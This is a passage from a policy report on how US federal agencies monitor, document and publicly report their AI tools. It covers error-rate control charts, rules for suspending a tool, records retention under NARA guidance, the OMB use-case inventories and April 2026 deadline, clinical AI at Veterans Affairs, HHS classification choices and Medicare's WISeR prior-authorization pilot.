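| A running total reaches four | 2.6 months | Nearly 8 years |

The program keeps the running total by adding each month's errors minus six, never letting the total fall below zero. Three months with seven, eight and seven errors would trigger the alarm, though no single month looks alarming. The running total is probably the best choice for most small programs. If a wrong decision could cost someone their home, the program should use the limit of eight and accept more false alarms.

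Large programs have the same problem with small groups. If a tenth of the 1,000 reviewed cases are rural, the limit for rural cases is 9.9%. If rural errors doubled, the overall rate would rise only from 4% to 4.4%, far below the overall limit of 5.9%. The program needs a separate chart for each group it has reason to worry about, and more reviews from the smaller groups.

These calculations assume that errors are independent. If one faulty scanner spoils 30 files in a day, the errors come in a cluster and the limits will be wrong. The 4% also comes from a test with its own margin of error, so the program should compare it with the error rate in the first few months of use. If that rate is worse, the program should not simply adopt it as the new baseline.

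A control chart can also detect changes too small to matter if the sample is very large. Dolin and colleagues propose that the monitoring team set a tolerance in advance and test whether performance has fallen by more than that. An agency could use the control chart as an early warning and the tolerance to decide when to stop using the system.

### Who receives the alarm, and what stops the tool

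A warning is useful only if someone is required to act on it. Participants in the NIST workshops said the plan for responding to anomalies found by monitoring was unclear. Agencies must have a plan to discontinue a failing tool, but OMB does not say who should receive a warning or what error rate should trigger the plan.

The loan program could send every alarm to the program manager and the official who accepted the risk, with a copy to the Chief AI Officer's staff. The copy matters because the first two may want to keep the tool running. If the program reviewed 1,000 cases a month, its written rules might be:

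| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Errors above 5.9% in one month | Investigate within five working days; staff recheck every recommended denial |
| Errors above 5.9% for two months, or above 8% once | Suspend the tool |
| Unexplained changes in the fixed test cases | Suspend the tool until a retest |
| Credible evidence of unlawful discrimination | Suspend the tool and notify the agency's lawyers |
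| No usable sample for two months | Suspend the tool, because nobody knows how well it works |

The 8% limit should reflect how much harm the program will tolerate. Managers should set it in advance, as with the pass mark for the original test.

Suspending the fraud-ranking tool would also do harm, because staff would catch fewer frauds and delay more honest applicants. They would need enough time and practice to do the work unaided, which staff at the Agriculture Department may lack after the cuts Will described. An agency that can't run a program without its AI has a strong incentive to ignore an alarm, so it should rehearse a suspension before it needs one.

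Before restarting the tool, the program should find out when the fault began and reopen the affected decisions, which it can do only if it kept the logs.

### Which records survive

Using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, according to *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) issued to agencies on 21 August 2026. Whether AI material is a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as whether staff rely on it in a decision, circulate it or save it in an agency system.

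| Material | Probably a record | Probably not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Saved in an agency system and circulated or used officially | Early research questions that an employee never saves, shares or uses |
| Outputs | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Results that the agency never acts on |
| Audit trails (logs of queries and results) | Captured for official business, such as an investigation | Kept only for an employee's convenience |
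| Software | Written by or for the agency, or significantly modified | Ordinary commercial products |

An audit trail does not become a record just because it is stored inside the AI system. An agency also does not necessarily "receive" information that a service such as ChatGPT or Claude retains only on its own platform. Some products let users turn the audit trail off.

An agency needs an approved schedule before it can destroy any record, but NARA notes that existing schedules allow quick disposal of two types. Transitory records are those an agency needs for less than 180 days and has no legal or financial obligation to keep, and it can destroy them when it no longer needs them. Intermediary records are those used to create a later record, and an agency can destroy them as soon as the later record exists.

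This could hinder later reviews. Suppose an official denies a disability claim after reading a language model's summary of the medical evidence. The summary is probably a record, since the official relied on it. But the agency might treat it as an intermediary record and delete it once the denial letter is written. The claimant could not then show on appeal that the summary had left out a diagnosis. The agency should keep the summary in the case file, because NARA also expects records policies to protect the rights of people affected by the government's actions.

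It is less clear whether low fraud scores count as records. An agency could argue that it never acted on the 950 unflagged applications and delete their scores, but not opening a file because of its low score could equally count as acting on it. NARA's examples mostly concern chatbots and do not settle the point, yet investigators would need the low scores to work out why the tool missed a fraud. Commercial models are not records, so an agency may be unable to rerun a case after the vendor withdraws the version it used.

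Agencies can solve most of these problems themselves. NARA gives them the main responsibility for deciding what is a record, and tells them to treat AI material as a record if they need it for legal or business reasons. An agency can therefore state in its monitoring plan that it needs the inputs, outputs, model versions and staff decisions, and set a retention period that meets that need. For the loan program, 180 days would be too short because outcomes take up to six months to arrive and applicants may appeal after that. The program should keep each log until the outcome is known and the time for appeals has passed.

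## Public reporting and the April 2026 deadline

Agencies keep most test results, assessments and monitoring logs internal, but each covered agency sends OMB a yearly inventory of its AI use cases and posts it online. For 2025, agencies listed 3,611 uses and classified 445 of them as high-impact. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it, and the inventory is the main public evidence of whether they met that deadline.

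### What agencies must publish

Under OMB's instructions for 2025, an agency must list a use individually if it is in development, in a pilot, deployed or newly retired. The requirement covers AI that a vendor built and AI inside a larger product. An agency that is unsure about a use should list it. The agency must list a retired use in one more inventory before dropping it.

Agencies have simpler reporting requirements for ordinary office tools. For 20 common tasks listed by OMB, such as transcribing meetings, summarizing long reports, sorting email and generating code, an agency only has to certify which ones it uses commercial AI for, which saves a lot of paperwork. According to FedScoop, an OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the large agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

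Bulk reporting leaves the most widespread AI in government the least documented. Das and colleagues found that 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot in their bulk reports. These reports don't cover what data Copilot handled or who checked its output. The Department of Energy (DOE) publishes estimated license counts with its bulk report, which at least show how widely staff could be using each kind of tool.

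Agencies must report each high-impact use in a separate entry rather than in bulk, even if it relies on an ordinary office chatbot. Separate entries are much more useful to outsiders. For example, GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) found Anthropic's Claude in 25 entries, mostly from the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). When the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, the public could see some of the work that the order would affect.

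An agency can report an AI use to OMB but leave it off its public list if publication would conflict with the law or government-wide policy. The usual grounds are the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which cover matters such as law enforcement techniques and trade secrets. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. OMB does not allow agencies to withhold a use to avoid embarrassment or to conceal inefficiency, mistakes or violations of law. Agencies also cannot withhold a use just because the public never interacts with the tool.

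Outsiders have little way to check these decisions. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, the independent register built from OMB's file, counts 24 entries with withheld details, 15 of them from NASA. That count excludes uses that agencies left out completely, and there may be many more of those. GAO found that the Internal Revenue Service had 126 active uses in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research.

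Each published entry describes the use's purpose, expected benefits, outputs and stage of development, and indicates whether it is high-impact. For pilots and deployed uses, agencies must also report who built the tool and whether it involves personal information. Only for deployed high-impact uses must they answer nine further questions, which cover testing, the impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, the fail-safe, appeals and feedback. Agencies answer the question about potential impacts in their own words and choose from set answers for the other eight, so a reader can learn that an agency tested a tool but not how, on which cases or with what result.

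### How to read an entry

A reader should first look at an entry's stage of development and impact classification, because these determine which questions the agency had to answer. A blank under "appeals" is normal for a pilot, but for a deployed high-impact use it means the agency skipped a required question. The reader should then check whether the description of the output fits the classification and whether other details fit the stage. The nine safeguard answers come next, where "in progress" means the safeguard is not yet in place. Finally, the reader should compare the entry with the previous year's.

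Hurricane Score, which ICE used for people living in the community during their immigration cases, shows why the last step matters. The tool gave each person a score from one to five, with a higher score meaning a greater likelihood of absconding. It had been in use since February 2019 and was high-impact, so DHS had to answer all nine questions. Das and colleagues compared the entries from two years:

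| Subject | 2024 entry | 2025 entry | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | False positives and bias | False positives only | Whether DHS reduced the bias or stopped reporting it |
| Response to the risks | Error analysis in testing, and monitoring | The score is one of many factors | How much weight officers gave the score |
| Demographic features | Included country of origin | Country of origin no longer listed | Whether DHS changed the model |
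| Challenging an outcome | An established process | The law precludes an appeal | Which law, and whether it applied in 2024 |

The 2025 entry does not mention that DHS had previously reported bias as a risk and country of origin as a feature. Each change could have a good explanation, but DHS gave none.

### Why growth is both 70% and 105%

GovExec reported that the number of AI uses rose by 105% in 2025, while FedScoop put the increase at nearly 70%. Both used a 2025 total of 3,611, but their totals for 2024 differed. GovExec's 2024 total of 1,757 fits an early count in the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, which gives over 1,700 uses as of 16 December 2024. Agencies kept submitting entries after that date, and OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* had 2,133 by 23 January 2025. The 69% increase from 2,133 to 3,611 is the better figure because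 it compares two nearly complete lists.

| Agency | Uses in 2024 | Uses in 2025 | High-impact in 2025 | High-impact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS | 271 | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 18 | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Energy | 79 | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Justice | 240 | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Social Security Administration | 23 | 33 | 9 | 27% |
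| All agencies | 2,133 | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

Even 69% overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase. But a NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much. NASA had started to list research and development uses that it previously left out. Without NASA, the total rose by 51%, and some of that increase may also come from better reporting. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) attributes the growth since 2023 partly to clearer instructions from OMB and partly to real expansion.

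Most of the 3,611 uses are not in operation. The independent register lists 1,040 as deployed, 440 as pilots, 1,479 as in development and 314 as retired. The rest have no clear stage. Many tools in development will never launch. Das and colleagues followed 543 uses that were in development in 2024 and found that by 2025 agencies had retired 128 and deployed only 75.

Sources differ even on the number of agencies, with Brookings counting 41 and GovExec 56. GovExec does not explain the difference, but its figure may include agencies that reported only common office tools or no AI at all.

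Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security account for 86% of the high-impact uses. HHS has the longest inventory but only two high-impact entries, which is surprising for a department whose work includes health insurance, child welfare and medical care. With so few high-impact entries, HHS publishes almost nothing about safeguards. The low share does not prove that HHS misclassified its tools, since much of its AI may do office work.

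### How many uses have safeguards?

The independent register reports that, for each safeguard, about 71% of the 445 high-impact uses have no answer. The figure is accurate but easy to misread because almost half of the 445 were not deployed and so did not have to answer. Das and colleagues found that 102 deployed high-impact uses, or 44.9%, left the question about potential impacts blank. This implies that 227 were deployed, which is the right denominator for judging how well agencies answered.

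| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | In place, as a share of 445 | In place, as a share of 227 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | – | 10% | 20% |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 8% | 16% |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 8% | 16% |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 9% | 18% |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | – | 10% | 20% |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 8% | 16% |
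| Appeals | 16 | 78 | 34 | 4% | 7% |
| Public feedback | 47 | 81 | – | 11% | 21% |

The shares in the last column are slightly too high because a few agencies also answered for uses that were not deployed. Das and colleagues counted only deployed uses and found established operator training in 41 of them (18.1%), rather than 45.

With the right denominator, agencies left about 44% of the required answers blank, well below 71%. That makes them look less secretive but not much safer, because each safeguard was in place for at most about a fifth of deployed high-impact uses. Brookings found that over 85% of these uses lacked some required information about safeguards. It presumably counted "in progress" as incomplete too, since its figure is much higher than the share of blanks.

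Appeals had the lowest figure, although some of the 34 "not applicable" answers are probably reasonable. The Coast Guard, for example, had a high-impact tool for spotting people in distress in the water, and it is hard to see what anyone would appeal. "Not applicable" is harder to accept for a tool that helps officials make decisions about individuals.

Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 94 of the 102 missing answers about potential impacts. The other agencies left the answer blank for eight of their 133 deployed high-impact uses (6%). VA completed its answers for 90 of the 94 uses in April 2026 and moved the other four out of deployment, but OMB's consolidated file apparently still shows the blanks.

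All these figures come from the agencies themselves, so a safeguard that an agency reports as in place may still be a poor one.

### Answers that appear and disappear

Das and colleagues also compared how agencies answered the same question about the same tool in 2024 and 2025. They included only tools for which agencies had to answer in both years, so a change in the rules could not explain a missing answer. Two departments accounted for most of the changes, one in each direction.

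| Question | Tools compared | New answers | From Justice | Lost answers | From VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it involve personal information? | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| Does it have a security authorization? | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |
| What data did the agency use? | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |

The Justice Department left the first two questions blank for every tool in 2024 and answered them for every tool in 2025. VA answered the question about personal information for nearly all its tools in 2024, but left it blank in 2025 for all 159 tools for which an answer was required. It is very unlikely that so many tools changed at once, and more likely that each department changed how it filled in the form. The inventory can therefore become more or less informative without any change in the AI.

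Sorelle Friedler, the computer scientist who contributed to M-24-10, told FedScoop that VA might still be taking the same care without publishing the details. But the missing details gave her "a lot less confidence" that it was.

Agencies can answer more questions without giving more information. Blank answers about demographic variables fell from 57.6% to 34.5% of the entries that had to answer, but the number of entries that named any variables also fell, from 65 to 36. The Interior Department answered "yes" about security authorization for 75.4% of its entries in 2024 and "no" for 88.4% in 2025. The answer changed from yes to no for 52 tools that the researchers could follow. Interior probably interpreted the question differently in 2025, since it is unlikely to have withdrawn 52 authorizations in a year.

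There is much less evidence about the safeguards themselves. Agencies had to report on an impact assessment in both years for only 26 of the tools, and for nine of those, the answer given in the first year was missing in the second.

A rewritten description can also affect whether a tool needs safeguards. In 2024, HHS listed a tool that would review reports about the safety of children released from its care and recommend which ones staff should deal with first. HHS classified it as safety-impacting. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* found a very similar entry in 2025 under a new title. That entry describes a tool that extracts information and checks whether forms are complete, with no mention of priorities, and HHS decided that it was not high-impact. This would be reasonable if the tool no longer ranks the reports, but if only the description changed, a tool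 that could affect how soon someone checks on a child has lost its safeguards.

Comparisons like these take a lot of work because most tools have no permanent public identifier. OMB requires an identifier for each use but lets agencies omit it from what they publish. In OMB's consolidated file for 2025, 704 entries had no identifier, and the 2024 file contained no identifiers. If OMB required agencies to publish a permanent identifier, anyone could follow a tool from one year to the next.

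### From the 2024 extensions to the 2026 deadline

April 2026 was the second deadline for these safeguards. The first, under M-24-10, was 1 December 2024, and most tools did not meet it. By 16 December, agencies had reported 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses (coincidentally the same number as the deployed uses of 2025). According to the CIO Council, OMB had given 206 of them (91%) extensions of up to a year. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, impact assessments and measures against emerging risks. OMB considered why each agency was late, how it would limit the risks in the meantime and whether switching off the AI would interrupt critical services.

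M-25-21 then set a new deadline 365 days after its publication. Agencies could keep operating high-impact tools during that year while they put the safeguards in place (Biometric Update, *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up*). A tool with a full extension therefore gained another four months, from December 2025 to April 2026. The government shutdown in autumn 2025 delayed publication of the inventories by eight weeks, to 28 January 2026, but the deadline for the safeguards did not move.

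FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the time of the deadline. Their replies and updated inventories varied widely:

| Agency | What it said or did | What remained unfinished or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had complied, and had paused or ended any use that fell short | It listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| Veterans Affairs | Said it had complied, and completed the answers for 90 uses | It retired four others or moved them back to development |
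| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Its inventory showed monitoring in progress and no completed independent review |
| State | Said it had ended no uses | It listed one pilot as retired, and gave no information on appeals for two other uses |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to end any use | Its inventory did not give risk levels |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Said it was still checking its uses | Its one deployed high-impact use did not meet all the requirements |
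| Energy | Did not reply | It reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, SBA | Had identified no high-impact uses | Whether those classifications were right |
| Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice, Homeland Security | Did not reply or post an update | Whether they had complied |

EPA's case is the clearest failure. Under M-25-21, it should have switched off its unfinished high-impact use on 3 April or obtained a waiver, and FedScoop reported neither. EPA may have finished the work soon afterward, since its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* page shows that the spreadsheet was revised again on 4 May. The machine-readable version on the same page dates from 7 April, so the two files may differ.

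VA's update matters most because of the number of tools it covers. It shows that a deadline can get a department to publish answers for 90 uses, and perhaps to remove some that weren't ready. But FedScoop did not report the answers, and VA's statement that it complied is not an independent check.

Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024. Two years should have been enough for most tools. Meeting the deadline would have been harder for new tools, such as the résumé-screening tool DHS first used in January 2026, but DHS could have finished the work before launching it.

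### Homeland Security, Justice and HHS since April

DHS posted its update in July 2026, more than three months late. A partial government shutdown was limiting its operations when the deadline arrived, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this did not excuse missing a date set a year earlier. FedScoop reported that DHS filled in the safeguard answers for most of its high-impact uses in the update. The department may have had the safeguards in place by April and been slow to publish them. If they were not in place, it should have switched the tools off until they were.

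The update also showed that the January inventory had been wrong about which tools were in use. ICE had listed a high-impact translation tool for immigration interviews as in development, but the new entry gave a start date of June 2025, about seven months before the January listing. The Coast Guard's tool for finding people in the water appeared in January as a pilot but had been operational since September 2024. Mistakes like these hide missing safeguards, because agencies don't have to answer the nine questions about a tool that is in development or a pilot. They also suggest that the number of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 was higher than 227.

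The new translation entry is a good example of disclosure because it lists the vendor, the risks and the measures against them. But DHS deleted its entry for AskTSA, a tool that sorted travelers' questions for human agents and had been in use since December 2024. OMB instructs agencies to keep retired tools on the list for another year, so DHS should have explained the deletion. The update also listed Hurricane Score and the résumé-screening tool as retired. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's questions before publication, so it is unclear whether the deadline influenced those retirements.

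The Justice Department does not appear to have published any update since the deadline. In January, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, and other parts of the department reported similar delays, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. All nine FBI uses were already deployed. The department may have finished the work by April without publishing it, but OMB told agencies to update their inventories to show compliance. The department has 114 high-impact uses, so its missing update leaves the largest gap in public information about whether agencies met the deadline.

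HHS had less to report because both of its high-impact uses were listed as in development, so no safeguard answers were due. Its inventory page showed no revision of the 2025 files as of June 2026. According to its inventory entry, however, a contractor began using one of the two tools, iVeri-Fi, in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with being in development. The tool checks identities for the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services. If the contractor uses it on real applications, it is at least a pilot and probably deployed, and HHS should have completed the safeguards by April.

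### Why waivers are rare

An agency that could not meet the deadline could legally keep a tool running if its Chief AI Officer granted a waiver for the missing practices. OMB told agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it by 3 April 2026. Even if the tool is secret, the agency must publish how many uses have a waiver and how many requirements it waived for each.

Despite these rules, almost no waivers have appeared. One of the few FedScoop found was the Energy Department's unnecessary waiver for a document-search tool, described earlier.

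The lack of waivers could mean that agencies are complying, but reclassifying a tool or calling it a pilot also takes less work than obtaining and renewing a waiver, and attracts less attention. FedScoop's reports describe 14 high-impact uses that agencies reclassified, retired or moved to an earlier stage between January and July 2026: six at DHS, four at VA, two at Energy, one at EPA and one at State. OMB wanted agencies to retire tools that could not comply, and some of the other changes may have been justified. But with a waiver, the public would have learned which safeguard was missing and why the agency needed the tool anyway.

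Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach, and thinks they could show how well the safeguards are working. A rise in waivers could therefore be a good sign if it came from agencies admitting gaps they had previously avoided reporting.

### The 2026 inventory

As of early December, OMB does not appear to have published instructions for the 2026 inventory. They may already exist, because OMB set the original dates for the 2025 inventory in internal guidance that June, and the public learned of them only when FedScoop obtained a copy. The law requires agencies to produce an inventory every year, whether or not OMB publishes instructions.

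New instructions could fix several of these problems with little extra work. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, a record of changes, and a reason for every reclassification. They also want the public files to show whether an agency skipped an answer, is still updating it, withheld it by law, or no longer had to give it. This last change would have prevented much of the confusion over the 445 high-impact uses, because readers could have seen which blanks broke the rules.

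## AI in federal healthcare

OMB presumes AI is high-impact when an agency uses it for the medical functions of devices, for patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment, for allocating care in public insurance, or for controlling health-insurance costs. In 2025, VA, which runs its own hospitals and clinics, reported 215 of its 367 AI uses as high-impact, while HHS, which runs Medicare and funds much of the country's medical research, reported only two of its 447.

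### Clinical AI at Veterans Affairs

VA's high-impact tools include software that assists with colonoscopies and breast exams, according to FedScoop, and a tool for summarizing clinical data, according to Government Executive (2026). VA's clinical tools do different jobs, so their errors have different consequences:

| Tool | Output | Example of a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy and breast-exam software | Suspicious areas for a clinician to check | Missing a cancer |
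| Clinical summaries | A short account of a long medical record | Leaving out a diagnosis |
| Ambient AI Scribe | A draft note based on the conversation during a visit | Recording a symptom the patient never mentioned |
| Care Assessment Needs score | A veteran's estimated risk of hospitalization or death | Ranking a very sick patient too low to get extra support |
| REACH VET | A list of the veterans at greatest estimated risk of suicide | Leaving out someone in danger |

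The VA launched REACH VET in 2017 to identify a very small group of veterans at the greatest risk of suicide, a speaker told a hearing in Congress. VA researchers have published unusually good evidence about the program. In *Predictive Modeling and Concentration of the Risk of Suicide*, McCarthy and colleagues (2015) built an early version of its model from VA health records, then tested it on cases they had held back. The 0.01% of patients with the highest scores died by suicide at about 60 times the average rate in the held-back data, compared with 82 times in the data used to build the model. A drop like this is normal because a model partly fits quirks of its training data.

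Identifying people at high risk helps only if they then get useful help. A 2021 evaluation by McCarthy and colleagues found that veterans flagged by the program received more outpatient care and had fewer recorded suicide attempts, but it did not find a reduction in deaths. VA is now developing another AI program to predict suicide attempts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The new program will need evidence that its predictions are accurate and that it benefits patients.

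VA may also have difficulty managing so many AI tools. Its inventory grew from 40 uses in 2023 to 229 in 2024, according to *Veterans Affairs*, GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee (Harris, 2025). VA officials told GAO that they had trouble getting enough technical resources and money, hiring people with AI skills, and buying generative AI without long delays. They also said that federal policy could be an obstacle, since privacy rules, for example, can prevent VA from sharing information about AI risks with other agencies.

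GAO recommended in December 2023 that VA correct its inventory, which lacked some required information and contained errors. Harris reported that VA had not done so by September 2025. VA's next inventory, published four months later, had blank answers about safeguards, as described earlier.

### Why a cleared device still needs a local test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI tools that read scans. It clears most of them after the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, meaning about as safe and effective for the same intended use. Clearance does not replace VA's own test, because the two serve different purposes:

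| | FDA clearance | VA's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this product about as safe and effective as a similar one? | Do our patients do better with it than with our current process? |
| Patients | Those in the manufacturer's studies | Veterans at the hospitals that will use it |
| Workflow | The conditions of the studies | VA's own equipment, staffing and time pressure |
| Version | The product as cleared | The product as installed, with local settings |

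Veterans are older than the general population and most are men, so colonoscopy software could perform differently on them than on the manufacturer's study patients. Women are a minority of VA's patients, so one hospital may see too few breast cancers to measure how many the breast-exam software misses. In that case, VA would have to pool cases from several hospitals. The workflow also matters because a doctor who sees many false alarms during a busy day may start to ignore the correct ones too.

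A case from outside the federal government, which predates the current rules, shows how much a model's performance can change at a new site. Epic, a company that sells medical records software, built a model to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reported only 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases there, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. The model had not gone through FDA clearance, so the case is not evidence about the quality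 of FDA's reviews.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), a later study at the same hospital, found that the model scored 0.87 on predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 on only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Many of the model's good predictions therefore came too late to be much use as a warning. The study used records from 2018 to 2020, so its results don't apply to the revised version Epic released in 2022, which hospitals can adapt to their own patients.

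A VA hospital could make the same mistake if it tested only whether a tool's scores matched the final diagnosis. It should also record when each score appeared and what the staff already knew at that point.

### Chat tools in VA clinics

VA gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools that they can use with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. VA lists neither as a high-impact use. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026) found that staff use the chat tools for much the same work as Ambient AI Scribe, which VA does classify as high-impact.

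The inspectors examined 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app. They judged 79 to be clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarizing patients' care. By sharing these prompts, staff were teaching each other to use the tools for clinical work. VA has no means of measuring how often staff use the tools this way, and it neither checks the prompts nor tests what they produce.

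VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and said users were responsible for how they used the tools. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool, unlike a search engine, generates new text that a clinician can paste into a medical record.

Because M-25-21 applies to each use separately, Copilot Chat can be high-impact for clinical notes but not for other work. The inspectors used it to review interview transcripts and documents, and checked its output against the originals. They concluded that this use was not high-impact because AI was not a principal basis for their decisions. If VA made a similar argument about Copilot Chat notes that a doctor reads and signs, it would need to explain why the argument does not also apply to Ambient AI Scribe, whose notes a doctor also reviews.

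VA OIG cites a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues of AI-written clinical notes. The rate of hallucinations (false or invented statements) was 1.5%, and 44% of them were major enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The AI also left out 3.5% of sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. The rates of major errors were therefore about 0.7% for hallucinations and 0.6% for omissions. Omissions are probably harder to catch, because a doctor reading the note has to remember what is missing. The study did not test VA's tools, whose error rates could be higher or lower.

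VA could not have calculated its own rate from its safety reports. The inspectors searched a reporting system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year and found no mention of AI. The lack of mentions is very weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and VA could not tell which records AI had helped write. A nurse who reported a wrong dose might not have known that a chatbot had introduced the error.

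In a preliminary memorandum, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026), VA's inspector general warned that the department had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The Chief AI Officer's team and the National AI Institute, a VA office with three staff, led the department's healthcare AI work through an informal collaboration. They gave clinicians the chat tools without first coordinating with VA's National Center for Patient Safety.

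One VA leader defended the light oversight by citing instructions to minimize bureaucracy and delegate risk management to the lowest reasonable level. OMB's memorandum contains those instructions, but it also requires safeguards proportionate to the risk. VA OIG concluded that VA had followed the instructions at the expense of the safeguards.

The inspector general recommended that VA define which clinical uses are allowed, evaluate whether to extend the safeguards for tools such as Ambient AI Scribe to the chat tools, and monitor AI risks through its existing safety programs. VA agreed with the first recommendation in principle and with the other two in full. It promised guidance on testing, impact assessments, monitoring and training, with penalties for inappropriate use, and it is working to add AI to its safety reports. It aims to carry out all three recommendations by April 2027. If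 these uses are high-impact, as the inspectors believe, that is a year after OMB's deadline for the safeguards.

### Why HHS reported only two high-impact uses

Neither of HHS's two high-impact uses was officially in operation when the department published its inventory. One will verify the identity of adults who apply to care for unaccompanied migrant children. The other is iVeri-Fi, the identity-checking tool discussed earlier. HHS decided that 13 other uses were not high-impact, although they fell into categories presumed to be high-impact.

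In the entries that FedScoop quoted, HHS argued that the AI only extracts data, so its output is not a principal basis for a decision. For example, a Palantir tool pulls details about parents from the free-text notices that border officials send when they separate a child from a parent. HHS had classified the tool as safety-impacting in 2024. Staff previously tracked this information "manually and inconsistently", so the tool may well be an improvement. But if it misreads a name and nobody checks the notice, HHS could take longer to find the child's parent.

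Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that HHS appeared to be using "principal basis" as a workaround, and noted that its justifications were only two sentences long. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings was surprised by the low count because OMB's definition explicitly covers human health and safety. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

However, the dispute over "principal basis" accounts for only a small part of the difference between HHS and VA. If HHS had classified all 13 disputed uses as high-impact, its total would be 15, or 3.4% of its inventory, compared with 59% at VA. HHS placed the other 432 uses outside the presumed categories.

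Much of this is probably legitimate, because HHS treats far fewer patients than VA does. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), its research agency, had 124 AI uses, according to Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026). That is 28% of the department's total, although some NIH uses are administrative and other divisions also do research. Only 48 of the 124 appear to be deployed. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA* gives NIH's figures for each stage as percentages, but they add up to 124, so they are almost certainly counts.

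It is unclear how many of HHS's other uses are administrative. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* mentions a tool for answering public records requests, one for staff questions about ethics rules, and a pilot at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that writes research reports. None of these would normally need the seven minimum practices.

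HHS's treatment of two scholarship tools is better evidence of misclassification than the low total. One tool would use generative AI to read essays from applicants to the National Health Service Corps and Nurse Corps and "do the first cut at scoring". The other would review documents that determine which clinics can employ members of these programs. HHS classified both as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, but FedScoop found that in 2025 it did not list them even as presumed high-impact. OMB's definition of high-impact AI covers access to education and employment, and a first score could easily determine which essays get a careful reading.

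### How Medicare's AI pilot works

HHS's most disputed use of AI is in deciding whether Medicare will cover certain treatments. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. It introduced prior authorization (a doctor's request for the insurer to approve a treatment in advance) for 13 services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes for wounds, steroid injections for back pain and some knee surgery.

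CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), describes the process:

1. The doctor sends the request and medical records to a private company, directly or through Medicare's regional contractor.
2. The company uses AI and other technology to compare the request with Medicare's existing coverage rules.
3. If the request meets the rules, the company approves it, automatically where possible.
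4. If the company intends to refuse, a clinician with relevant expertise must review the case first.
5. The company normally replies within three days, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient.
6. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and discuss it with another clinician.

A doctor can skip the request for prior approval, but Medicare then reviews the claim before paying it. After a refusal, the doctor can still provide the treatment and appeal if Medicare denies the claim. But the patient must first receive a warning that Medicare may not pay, and many people could not risk the bill. If they cancel the treatment, there is no denied claim to appeal.

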